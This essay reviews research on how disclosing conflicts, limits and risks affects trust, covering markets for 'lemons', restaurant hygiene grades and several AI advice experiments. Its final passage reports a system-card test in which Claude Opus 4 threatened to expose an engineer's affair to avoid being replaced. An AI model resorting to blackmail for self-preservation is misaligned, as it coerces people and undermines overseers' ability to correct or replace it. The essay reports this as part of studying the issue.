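An adviser has a conflict of interest if they gain from advice that is bad for the client. The usual remedy is to disclose the conflict so that the client can be more sceptical. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can also make the advice worse.

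Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment, in which 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. The estimators saw six jars of coins briefly from a distance and earned money for guessing their value accurately. The advisers examined the jars closely and suggested a value to the estimators. Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate, while others earned more if the estimator guessed too high. A note under the advice disclosed this conflict of interest to only some of the estimators. The jars' true values averaged $18.16.

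| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimator knew about the conflict. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the scepticism they expected, or because they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned (moral licensing).

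The estimators became more sceptical when they knew about the conflict. Their guesses were $7.64 away from the advice on average, compared with $5.17 when they didn't know, although this difference could be due to chance. But the advice had risen by $4, so the extra scepticism didn't cancel the extra exaggeration.

The harm to estimators is less clear than the harm to the advice. Advisers without a conflict tended to underestimate the jars' value, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. With disclosure, the estimators' average guess was almost exactly right, but they did worse because their individual guesses missed by more, both above and below the true value. Sah (2019) repeated an experiment from a later paper, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), and found little or no effect on the people receiving the advice. A register of replications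 nonetheless lists the attempt as successful, presumably because advisers again gave more biased advice.

People may also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. The researchers warned some students that the suggestion came from somebody who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

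Disclosure can even make people follow advice that they trust less. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports an experiment with 240 people in Pittsburgh, paired with strangers. One person in each pair advised the other on which of two die rolls, A or B, to choose for prizes. Roll A had clearly better prizes, and 98% of people in a pilot study preferred it. Advisers with a conflict of interest got a roll of their own only if the other person chose B. When these advisers kept quiet about the conflict, 42% of people chose B, compared with 76% when the advisers had to disclose it in writing.

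Everyone could see the prizes, so the disclosure didn't make B look better. Among people whose adviser recommended B, disclosure lowered trust from 3.35 to 2.86 out of 5 but raised discomfort about refusing from 2.57 to 3.14. Sah and colleagues compare this to the pressure people feel when a beggar asks them for money. Telling someone "I gain if you choose B" sounds like asking them to choose it. The prizes were small, but in a second experiment with more valuable ones, disclosure raised the share choosing B from 30% to 75%.

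In a third experiment, people learned about the conflict either from their adviser or from the experimenters, without the adviser knowing. When the adviser told them, 75% chose B, compared with 53% when the experimenters did. Even 53% is no better than the rates without disclosure in the earlier experiments, though the prizes and participants differed. The pressure also eased when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

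Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid conflicts of interest. In three experiments by Sah and Loewenstein, disclosure deterred advisers from accepting such conflicts. Laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public have had mixed results. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of branded and generic drugs. But a federal law hardly changed average payments, and led companies to pay more money to fewer doctors.

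### Does this happen with AI?

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) looked for the effect in an exploratory survey of 52 people. They read short paragraphs about finance, medicine or AI and gave 378 sets of ratings. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. One participant wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. Todkar calls such reactions a transparency paradox, although they are the opposite of the loss of trust that Hyde describes.

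The survey shows that some people read a disclaimer this way, but not how many do or whether it changes their behavior. The disclaimer's placement had no significant effect on how much people said it influenced them. That question was also a poor measure, because people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was none, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 when there was one. Todkar compares trust between subjects but doesn't report whether people trusted the same kind of paragraph more with a disclaimer than without.

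Larger experiments give little sign that a standing disclaimer makes people rely on AI more. The medical students changed their minds about equally often with and without the warning, and the people answering LSAT questions followed bad advice less often with a disclaimer. A disclaimer might be expected to produce the blemishing effect because it is mild, comes after the answer and reaches people who are barely paying attention. One reason it didn't may be that a chatbot's accuracy matters much more to its users than the number of colours matters to someone buying boots.

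The delayed effect is also unlikely with a line that people see under every answer. It is more plausible with a list of weaknesses that someone reads once, when a product launches. A month later, they may remember that the developer was frank but forget which tasks to avoid.

A chatbot that discloses a commercial interest probably puts less pressure on people than a human adviser who does the same, because users usually decide in private and may not mind disappointing a machine. But moral licensing could still affect the company behind the chatbot, if managers feel that a disclaimer entitles them to release a less reliable product. Experiments with students and jars of coins can't show whether this happens.

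The excuse effect has the best support, because Dzindolet and colleagues found it with an automated aid. Their students had already seen the aid fail, so the explanation addressed an existing doubt. Li and colleagues told people that their AI was overconfident, but most of them had not noticed any problem, and they lost trust. Whether trust rises or falls can depend on what people expected beforehand. Someone who thinks a chatbot is wrong 30% of the time should trust it more after learning that the true figure is 10%, while someone who had assumed 2% should trust it less.

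If admitting a weakness makes people rely on a system more without showing them which answers to doubt, it helps people who are less accurate than the system and harms those who are more accurate.

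## What do people assume about risks that go unmentioned?

A developer that admits a weakness usually competes with others that say nothing about theirs. Suppose product A fails 1% of the time and its maker says so, while product B fails 3% of the time and its maker doesn't mention it. A buyer who knew both failure rates would choose A. But a buyer who reads only about B may not think about failures at all, and then B seems safer.

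### Why a risk seems bigger once somebody mentions it

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, called this the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common things are easier to remember, but so are famous or vivid ones.

In one study, people heard a list of 39 names, of which 19 belonged to famous people of one sex and 20 to less famous people of the other. When asked whether the list had more men or more women, 80 of 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Another group tried to recall the names and remembered an average of 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others.

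Judgements of danger show similar errors. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people how often various things kill. According to Read the Sequences' *Availability*, participants thought accidents caused about as many deaths as disease, when disease caused about 16 times as many. They also thought homicide was more common than suicide, when suicide was twice as common. Lichtenstein and colleagues traced such errors partly to how often people hear about a cause of death and how memorable it is. Telling people to avoid these biases did not help.

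A fault a developer has described comes to mind more easily than one nobody has mentioned. This probably matters most when the disclosure is vague, since a buyer who reads "1%" doesn't have to guess how common the fault is.

People also tend not to notice that information is missing, which consumer researchers call omission neglect. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people how often different problems stop a car from starting. Some people saw six problems and the category "all other problems", while others saw only three of the six and the same category. The people with the short list should have put the share of the three missing problems under "all other problems", but they gave much of it to the problems they could see. Splitting a problem into two also made it seem more important, so a developer who describes one risk under several headings may make it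 look larger.

Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003), in *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, found that descriptions also change what people think is important. They had 171 students read comments on one of two sets of four features of a bicycle, then list the features that matter most in any bicycle. On average, students listed 2.25 of the four features they had read about and 1.23 of the four in the other set. The gap was about as large for unfavourable comments as for favourable ones. Only the 18 students who knew most about bicycles showed no clear bias.

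Disclosing a fault could hurt a developer twice, because customers learn that the fault exists and may also come to see that kind of fault as especially important. But giving it this extra weight may be partly reasonable. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues point out that people normally expect a speaker to mention what is relevant, so they may infer that a fault is serious because its maker reported it.

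### Judging two products side by side

Omission neglect is weaker when people can compare products. In their second experiment, Sanbonmatsu and colleagues asked 83 students to rate a car after reading its price and three good features. On a scale from −4 to 4, its average rating was 1.29 when students saw it alone and 0.66 when they also read about a second car with six different good features. The second car seems to have reminded students how much they didn't know about the first. The researchers acknowledge that it may also have made the first car look worse by having more good features.

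Their third experiment avoids this problem because it had no second car. Before rating the car, 98 students divided 100% of importance among a list of features. The list had either the three features in the car's description or nine features that included those three, and both versions had a category for everything else. Students with the short list gave the three described features 81% of the importance and rated the car 1.65, while those with the long list gave them 35% and rated the car 0.31. Seeing the longer list was enough to make people more cautious about a description that left most of those features out.

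Similarly, reading about A's fault can prompt a buyer to ask how often B fails, but she still has to guess the answer. Suppose she thinks B either fails 3% of the time or has no fault. She should choose A only if she thinks the chance that B has the fault is more than one in three, because B's expected failure rate would then be higher than A's 1%. If she assumes that B has no fault because none is mentioned, she will choose B even when she compares the two side by side.

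Research on consumer inference suggests that such guesses can themselves be a problem. In *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge*, Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney (2026) write that people who notice a gap often fill it with an inference, which makes them more confident. But *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* reports that people who are more sensitive to omissions make more appropriate evaluations. Noticing a gap probably helps on the whole, but not if the buyer then assumes that everything is fine.

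### Do people treat silence as bad news?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game that tested what people assume when information is withheld. A sender knew a number and could reveal or withhold it, but could not lie about it. A receiver then tried to guess the number accurately, while the sender wanted the guess to be high.

To see how receivers should treat silence, suppose the number is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. A receiver who infers nothing from silence will guess 3, the average. Senders with a 4 or 5 then do better by revealing it, so the silent senders are those with a 1, 2 or 3, and their average is 2. Once receivers realise this and guess 2, senders with a 3 also do better by revealing it. Silence now means a 1 or a 2, so receivers should guess 1.5, and senders with a 2 will start to reveal it. In the end, only senders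 with a 1 have no reason to reveal it. Economists call this process unravelling.

In the experiment, senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, but many receivers were not sceptical enough when they saw no number. Their guesses closely followed their stated beliefs, so they seem to have really thought the withheld numbers were higher than they were. Senders predicted what receivers would do accurately on average, and how much they withheld was strongly related to those predictions.

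The receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback. Feedback reveals the sender's strategy, so a receiver who keeps learning that the withheld number was a 1 or a 2 has good reason to guess lower next time.

The game also made silence much easier to notice than usual. Receivers knew that the sender had seen a number and chosen not to show it. Someone who signs up for a chatbot may not know whether its developer ever measured how often it gets drug doses wrong. If people trust too much even when they can see that someone is withholding information, they will probably trust even more when they can't, which weakens a developer's commercial reason to disclose.

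### Do users discover hidden unreliability for themselves?

A developer's silence would matter less if users soon learned from experience how reliable a system was. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible, even if it was false.

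The adviser was right in all, half or none of the first four discussions. On the fifth and last question, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often people who chatted with the adviser switched to its answer on that question.

| Last question, and whether people got feedback | Adviser always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of own answer, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
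| Unsure of own answer, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure of own answer and right, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Sure of own answer and right, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |

The first two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students. The last two come from a third experiment with 420 students, which randomly assigned whether they got feedback, meaning they saw the correct answer after each discussion. Students who got feedback followed an adviser with a good record much more often than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the gap between the two kinds of adviser, 38% versus 48%, could easily be due to chance.

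In the third experiment, the adviser was always wrong on the last question, so the 67% who followed the previously helpful adviser gave up a right answer. They had some reason to follow it, because the adviser had been right four times out of four and had corrected two answers they were confident about. Feedback had brought their trust in line with the adviser's record, but they couldn't tell from the feedback that this answer was an exception.

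Everyone in the first two experiments was told that the adviser "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically. Chatbots carry similar general warnings. Of the people who got no feedback, 89% still followed an adviser that had been wrong every time. Because everyone received the warning, the experiments don't show whether it had any effect.

People did notice some of the false advice. In the third experiment, when people who got no feedback disagreed with the adviser in the first four discussions, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. But rejecting a claim didn't make them warier of the adviser later. In the second experiment, people rated the always-wrong adviser as making more errors than the always-right one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed both about equally often.

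The fourth experiment compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with human advisers and gave all participants feedback. When people disagreed with their adviser on the first question, they switched to the AI's answer 83% of the time and to the human's 50% of the time. By the last question, people switched to the AI's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI mostly starts high and falls when people see errors, rather than growing as the AI gets answers right. Most of their results fit this conclusion, but one exploratory comparison suggests that a perfect record also raised trust somewhat, from 74% to 90%.

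People might catch an adviser that is always wrong if they had more than four discussions with it, but a small fault is much harder to discover. After 50 uses, about 22% of product B's users will never have seen it fail, while about 40% of product A's users will have seen at least one failure. These figures assume that users recognise every failure. If they recognise only one in five, about 74% of B's users will have noticed nothing wrong.

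### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

Users may also stop looking for errors because having an answer makes them feel they know enough. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the cartoon *Momo*, and chose ones that the AI they used, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

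In the first experiment, people said "I don't know" or otherwise declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask it. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. People also declined far less often with AI in the fourth and fifth experiments, which used similar questions but didn't ask people how confident they were. This happened even when the AI's answer appeared without anyone requesting it. In the third experiment, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

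At first there was no penalty for a wrong answer, so giving an answer was not in itself foolish. But people with AI got fewer questions right. Across the groups with no money at stake in the last three experiments, people got 27.5% right without AI and 9.2% with it. Some must have accepted the AI's answer to questions they would otherwise have got right.

The researchers then paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Saying "I don't know" cost nothing, so answering was only worthwhile with at least an even chance of being right. In the fourth experiment, which reminded people of these stakes before every question, the payments raised the share of "I don't know" responses from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. When paid, people with AI also asked for its advice less often and got more questions right (16% instead of 11%).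 But on these averages, they would still have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without AI.

The design exaggerates the harm that AI does in ordinary use, because the advice was almost always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually right. If they do, they will often benefit. But the experiments show that people's own uncertainty doesn't reliably protect them from a system that doesn't reveal its limits. If the AI had declined to answer the film questions, its users would probably have done about as well as the people without it.

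### A candid system and a silent one

Neither Jones and colleagues nor Marcoccia and colleagues compared an AI that disclosed its limits with one that didn't, so we can only infer how the two would differ. A system that doesn't mention its limits seems to have the advantage when people judge it alone and rarely learn whether its answers were right. That describes much of everyday chatbot use, such as asking for career advice or the history of a village. A programmer whose code fails within seconds would find out sooner that such a system was unreliable.

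A candid developer can try to make its rivals' silence easier to see. Publishing a 1% error rate on drug doses mainly draws attention to that risk. The same figure would look better in a table of all competing systems, with "not disclosed" next to any whose developer had published no figure. Business customers could ask for such a table before they buy. People choosing a chatbot for themselves would probably need someone else to compile it.

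## Does candour pay when buyers cannot check quality?

A table that marks some developers "not disclosed" helps a candid developer only if buyers draw the right conclusion from those words. Economists have studied this problem since 1970, mostly using examples such as used cars and boxes of fruit. One of their arguments implies that good products will disappear from the market, while another implies that almost every seller will tell the truth even if no law requires it.

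### Why bad products can drive out good ones

The pessimistic argument comes from Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). ("Lemon" is American slang for a car that turns out to be defective.) The owner of a used car knows whether it is a lemon but the buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars of the same model sell for the same price.

Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 100, owners will sell for any price that is at least their car's quality, and buyers value every car at one and a half times its quality. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should be sold. A buyer who expects average quality, 50, will pay 75. But at that price, owners of the best quarter of the cars won't sell. The average quality of the rest is 37.5, so buyers will pay only 56. More owners then withdraw, the price falls to 42, and so on until nobody sells.

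Real used-car markets don't vanish, but good cars are driven out even when no seller commits fraud and no buyer is fooled. Buyers correctly expect bad cars, so they lower their offers, and owners of good cars won't sell at those prices. With AI systems, the obstacle is the cost of building a reliable product rather than an owner's reluctance to sell. A developer that spends a year cutting its system's error rate from 3% to 1% can't recover the money if buyers can't tell the difference, and will probably spend the next year on something they can see.

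### Why silence should not last

A seller with a good car would do better if they could prove it was good. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that if sellers can prove quality, those with average and bad products end up disclosing too. This is the unravelling argument, introduced earlier with five possible numbers. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers pay whatever quality they expect, an undisclosed product sells for 50 at first. The price falls to 25 once every seller above 50 has disclosed, then to 12.5, and so on, until only a seller with a quality of 0 has no reason to disclose.

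Grossman's own version has a single seller. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. If the seller labels the box "at least six", buyers can infer that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". By the same reasoning, they can infer that a box with a blank label is empty. Milgrom describes a salesman who can hide facts about his product but can't misstate them. If buyers can tell when he is hiding something, they assume the hidden information is very bad, so his best response is to hide nothing.

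If markets worked this way, a law against lying would be enough, and requiring developers to publish their error rates would add nothing.

### How trusting buyers stop the process

Unravelling requires buyers to treat silence as bad news, and many people in the earlier laboratory game were too trusting to do so. To see how much this matters, suppose a share n of buyers assume that silent sellers are of average quality, 50, while the rest work out the silent sellers' true average. A silent seller then gets the average of what the two kinds of buyer will pay.

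Suppose all sellers below some quality t stay silent. Their true average is t/2, so silence earns 50n + (1 − n)t/2. A seller exactly at t must get the same from disclosing as from keeping quiet, which means that

t = 50n + (1 − n)t/2, and therefore t = 100n/(1 + n).

| Share of trusting buyers (n) | Sellers who stay silent | Average quality of silent sellers | What silence earns |
|---|---|---|---|
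| 0% | none | – | 0 |
| 10% | below 9 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 25% | below 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 50% | below 33 | 17 | 33 |
| 100% | below 50 | 25 | 50 |

When half of buyers are trusting, two thirds of sellers still disclose, but the bottom third stay silent. These are the sellers buyers most need to know about, and they earn twice what their products are worth. The trusting buyers bear the loss, paying 50 for something worth 17 on average.

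Two changes make the outcome worse, and the research on unmentioned risks suggests that both are realistic. Trusting buyers may not think of the risk at all, and so assume that a silent seller's quality is above average. If they assume a quality of 80 and make up half of the market, every seller below 53 stays silent. Disclosure may also leave the seller worse off, either because it requires spending money (on an outside audit, say) or because buyers give a fault more weight once somebody has mentioned it. If this loss is 10 points, sellers below 20 stay silent even when every buyer is fully sceptical. When half of buyers are trusting and assume a quality of 50, the same loss raises the threshold below which sellers stay silent from 33 to 47.

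### What else has to be true

Grossman's result applies to claims that buyers can easily check after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor who claims to be the best ulcer specialist in the world has disclosed nothing, because nobody can say what "best" means. "Our most reliable model yet" is the same kind of claim. An error rate on a public test is much more like the diamond's weight, though buyers still have to judge whether the test resembles their own questions.

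Grossman suggests that a warranty can reveal quality that is too hard to describe. Buyers can easily tell when a car has broken down, even if nobody can easily specify how well it is built. If a seller offers less than a full warranty, buyers should suspect that the seller expects breakdowns. An AI developer could similarly promise to pay for certain kinds of wrong answer.

Buyers must also know that the seller has the information. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, point out that a firm may be silent because it never tested its product. Firms that tested and got bad results can then hide among those that didn't. In the 0-to-100 market, if half of the sellers don't know their own quality, informed sellers below 41 stay silent even though every buyer is perfectly sceptical. If only a fifth don't know, the threshold is still 31. (For a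 share u of uninformed sellers, it is 100√u/(1 + √u).)

The argument also assumes that buyers agree on what makes a product good. A rule that stops a chatbot from describing violence may attract a school and put off a crime novelist. Hotz and Xiao (2006) show in *Strategic Information Disclosure* that when products have several attributes and customers want different things, a firm may prefer not to disclose information, even if disclosure is free and its product is good.

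In practice, sellers withhold so much that Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, made the failure of unravelling one of the three main theoretical questions in their review. For example, Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, found that before US law required nutrition labels, low-fat salad dressings carried them and most of the fattiest ones didn't. The fattiest dressings lost market share once they had to carry labels, which suggests that shoppers had not already read a missing label as "very fatty".

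### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Requiring every developer to publish what it knows may be a flawed remedy because, as Polinsky and Shavell argue, a firm can avoid having bad news to publish by not looking for it.

Suppose that in the 0-to-100 market, the law makes sellers publish any test result. Buyers then know that a silent seller hasn't tested, and pay 50. A seller who tests will get a price between 0 and 100, and the average of those prices is also 50. Testing therefore doesn't raise the average price a seller gets, so any seller who has to pay for it will skip it.

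Now suppose that disclosure is voluntary and half of the sellers have tested. A seller who stays silent earns 41, as above. A seller who tests can publish a result above 41 and withhold one below it, and so earns about 59 on average. Testing is worth about 17 points to the seller because bad results can be kept secret.

In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, testing is still worth something to firms under a duty to disclose, since a firm that knows its risk can set a better price. But it is always worth less than when disclosure is voluntary. It is therefore unclear which rule is better for society. Under a duty to disclose, buyers learn everything that firms know, but firms test less and so have less to tell them. Under voluntary disclosure, firms test more and publish more good news, but buyers never see the bad results and are unfairly suspicious of firms that haven't tested.

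The model doesn't show which effect is larger for any real product, and Polinsky and Shavell report that they found no simple condition that determines this. They also treat testing only as a way to inform buyers. AI developers test partly to fix the problems they find, so they would keep some incentive to test under any disclosure rule.

The problem disappears if the law can require sellers to run the tests as well as publish the results. Polinsky and Shavell agree that disclosure should then be compulsory, but they doubt that regulators know enough to specify the right tests. For example, US rules required bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a rider of only 150 pounds, and mattress manufacturers to test fire resistance for only 30 minutes. A complete list of tests would be far harder to write for a chatbot that answers questions about anything.

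Liability rules also affect whether buyers need disclosure. Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm its product does, however careful it was. Buyers then don't need to know the risk, because they will be compensated. The firm still wants to know it, and charges more for a riskier product. Under ordinary negligence rules, a firm that takes the required care isn't liable, so its customers bear the remaining risk and the choice between the two disclosure rules matters as before.

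Polinsky and Shavell also consider a case where users can reduce the harm themselves, which fits AI advice well. If the firm is strictly liable except towards users who failed to take reasonable precautions, it gains by disclosing even bad news. Having to take precautions puts customers off, and accidents cost the firm compensation, so it wants users to take exactly the precautions that the risk calls for. An AI developer under this liability rule would want to tell people which answers to check.

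### A simulated market for AI systems

In *When Life Gives You AI*, a paper for the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how buyers behave in a market with lemons. In the study, 330 people each made 30 decisions about whether a photographed skin lesion was cancerous, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins (about 10 US cents) for each right answer and learned after every decision whether it was right.

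Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group, and a fresh set of ten appeared for each decision, so nobody could find a good system and stick with it. Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others also saw each system's accuracy in tests, which was high for all the good systems and a third of the bad ones. A system with low test accuracy was therefore always bad, but one with high test accuracy could be good or bad, much as an impressive benchmark score may not carry over to real use. A final group, in the market with nine bad systems, also saw the quality of each system's training data, which always identified the good one.

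The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. The table compares this with the accuracy people could expect from the AI systems, and shows how often people delegated to them.

| Bad systems out of ten | Accuracy of a system picked blindly | Accuracy of a system picked for its high test score | Decisions people delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% |
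| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% |

The last column combines the groups with and without accuracy figures, because showing the figures made no significant difference to how often people delegated. Most people should have delegated everything in the first market and nothing in the third. They did delegate more in the first than in the third, but the difference was much too small. Feedback on 30 decisions hardly helped. People who saw no accuracy figures overestimated the number of bad systems where there were few and underestimated it where there were many, and their estimates did not improve significantly.

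In all three markets, people who saw the accuracy figures chose bad systems less often. This gave them about 1.2 more right answers in every ten decisions when three systems were bad and 0.8 more when six were. With nine bad systems, the gain was 0.3 and could easily be due to chance. Erlei and colleagues also report that people in this last market chose bad systems 55 percentage points more often than was optimal. That can't be right, because even someone who always picked systems with high scores would get a bad one 75% of the time, and adding 55 points to that exceeds 100%.

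The researchers' own estimates show that the benefit offset about two thirds of the damage from doubling the number of bad systems, although they say it was strong enough to offset the doubling. Without accuracy figures, going from three bad systems to six cost people 39 coins per ten decisions. People who faced six bad systems but saw the figures earned 14 coins less than people who faced three and saw nothing. Among people who saw the figures, the same doubling cost more, about 50 coins, because they had more to lose.

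Full disclosure raised earnings much more, by about three right answers in ten compared with no disclosure. Even so, these 30 people delegated only 58% of their decisions to a system they could identify as right 90% of the time. People delegated about as often when they chose blindly in the market with three bad systems. Keeping the other decisions for themselves cost the 30 people 147 coins each, or almost five right answers out of 30, which implies that they got only about half of those decisions right.

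Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI may explain the result, but they tested none of these. The result fits the earlier point that people judge their own accuracy poorly, because knowing exactly how accurate a system is doesn't help someone who wrongly thinks they are just as accurate.

Publishing accuracy scores moved customers towards high-scoring systems but didn't attract new customers, so a developer that publishes a good score gains at its rivals' expense. A third of the bad systems also had high scores and would have gained by publishing them. The other bad systems would have lost, even if customers had wanted to reward honesty, because only bad systems had low scores. The experiment had no real sellers and prices were fixed, so it can't show which sellers would have chosen to publish.

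### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Diners face a similar problem because they can't inspect restaurant kitchens. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the grade from their latest hygiene inspection. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose by about 5%, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. The study became a standard example of disclosure that works, and Erlei and colleagues cite hygiene grades among the evidence that disclosure can improve markets.

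The evidence that the grades reduced illness has not held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, used better data and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before the grades were introduced. Illness then fell just as much in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. This also weakens the case that kitchens became cleaner, because the illness figures were the best evidence for it. Inspectors may simply mark more leniently when they know that a lost point would take away a restaurant's A.

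Maricopa County in Arizona made its restaurant inspection grades voluntary in 2011, which allows a direct test of unravelling. *Incomplete Disclosure* reports that only 58% of inspections led to a published grade, although publishing cost almost nothing. Restaurants with worse results disclosed less, but among those with an A, the very best were less likely to publish than those that had barely earned it. The likely reason is that excellent restaurants already have a reputation and don't need a grade card. Since both the best and the worst restaurants may withhold their grades, a diner who treats a missing grade as bad news will sometimes be wrong. Similarly, a famous AI developer might not publish an error rate because it already has a good reputation, or because the figure is poor.

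Grades also give sellers an incentive to raise their scores instead of improving the product. Erlei and colleagues mention that public report cards on healthcare providers led some to select patients by risk. A developer could similarly raise a chatbot's published accuracy by making it decline hard questions.

### A sales call from a machine

Chatbots can lose most of their sales by admitting that they are machines. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports a large field experiment with a Chinese financial company, in which either a human or a voice chatbot telephoned more than 6,200 customers to offer them a new loan. When the chatbot didn't say what it was, it sold as well as the company's proficient salespeople and four times as well as its inexperienced ones. Its sales fell by almost 80%, to slightly below those of the inexperienced salespeople, when it said at the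 start of the call that it was a machine.

The chatbot disclosed its identity but not its limits, so customers learned nothing directly about the loan or how well the chatbot could explain it. Even so, they cut the conversation short and judged the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic than did customers who received the same service without the disclosure. The negative effect was smaller when the disclosure came later in the call, and among customers with more experience of AI.

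The researchers measured sales, which doesn't show whether customers were wrong to hang up. Somebody who turns down an unsolicited loan may be better off. But unless a law requires the announcement, companies have a clear incentive not to make it, because a firm that did would lose four sales in five to competitors that didn't. People have become far more used to AI since 2019, so the loss of sales may be smaller today.

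### Hospitals that admit their mistakes

Hospitals have usually advised doctors to say little after an error, for fear of lawsuits. The fear is reasonable, because most patients harmed by negligent care never sue, and many don't know there was an error. *Disclosure of Medical Injury to Patients* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2007) modelled the effects of telling them and concluded that litigation would probably grow.

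From 2001 the University of Michigan Health System investigated errors itself, told patients what it had found, apologised, and offered compensation where its care had been at fault. It continued to defend care it considered sound. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, found that new claims fell from 7.0 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.1 to 0.8. Liability costs fell by more than half. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of this period, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the programme.

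A later study, *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018), compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar approach with other hospitals. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, total liability costs showed no clear change, and trends did not worsen at any of them. The safest reading of both studies is that candour did not produce the predicted wave of claims, though it is less certain whether candour reduces them.

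Besides disclosing their errors, the hospitals offered compensation, which works like Grossman's warranty because, unlike an apology, it costs them money. They were also talking to patients who had already been harmed and often suspected that something had gone wrong, so the admission addressed an existing doubt instead of creating one. The explanation did the same for the students whose automated aid had failed. A developer that publishes its chatbot's error rate before launch is addressing people who haven't yet been harmed and may never have thought about errors. The hospital studies also counted claims, so they don't show whether future patients chose a candid hospital over a silent one.

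## What has happened to AI developers that published bad news?

Hospitals that admitted their mistakes avoided the surge in claims lawyers had feared. AI developers have a much shorter record of candour. Over that time they have faced alarming headlines and lawsuits, and their sales have grown quickly. It's hard to tell which of these resulted from candour.

### The blackmail test

In May 2025 the AI developer Anthropic released a model called Claude Opus 4, along with a 120-page system card. In one test described in the card, the model worked inside a fictional company and could read staff emails, which showed that a newer system was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. When the testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its situation, it frequently threatened to expose the affair if it was shut down. *When an AI model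 misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes headlines saying that the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail".

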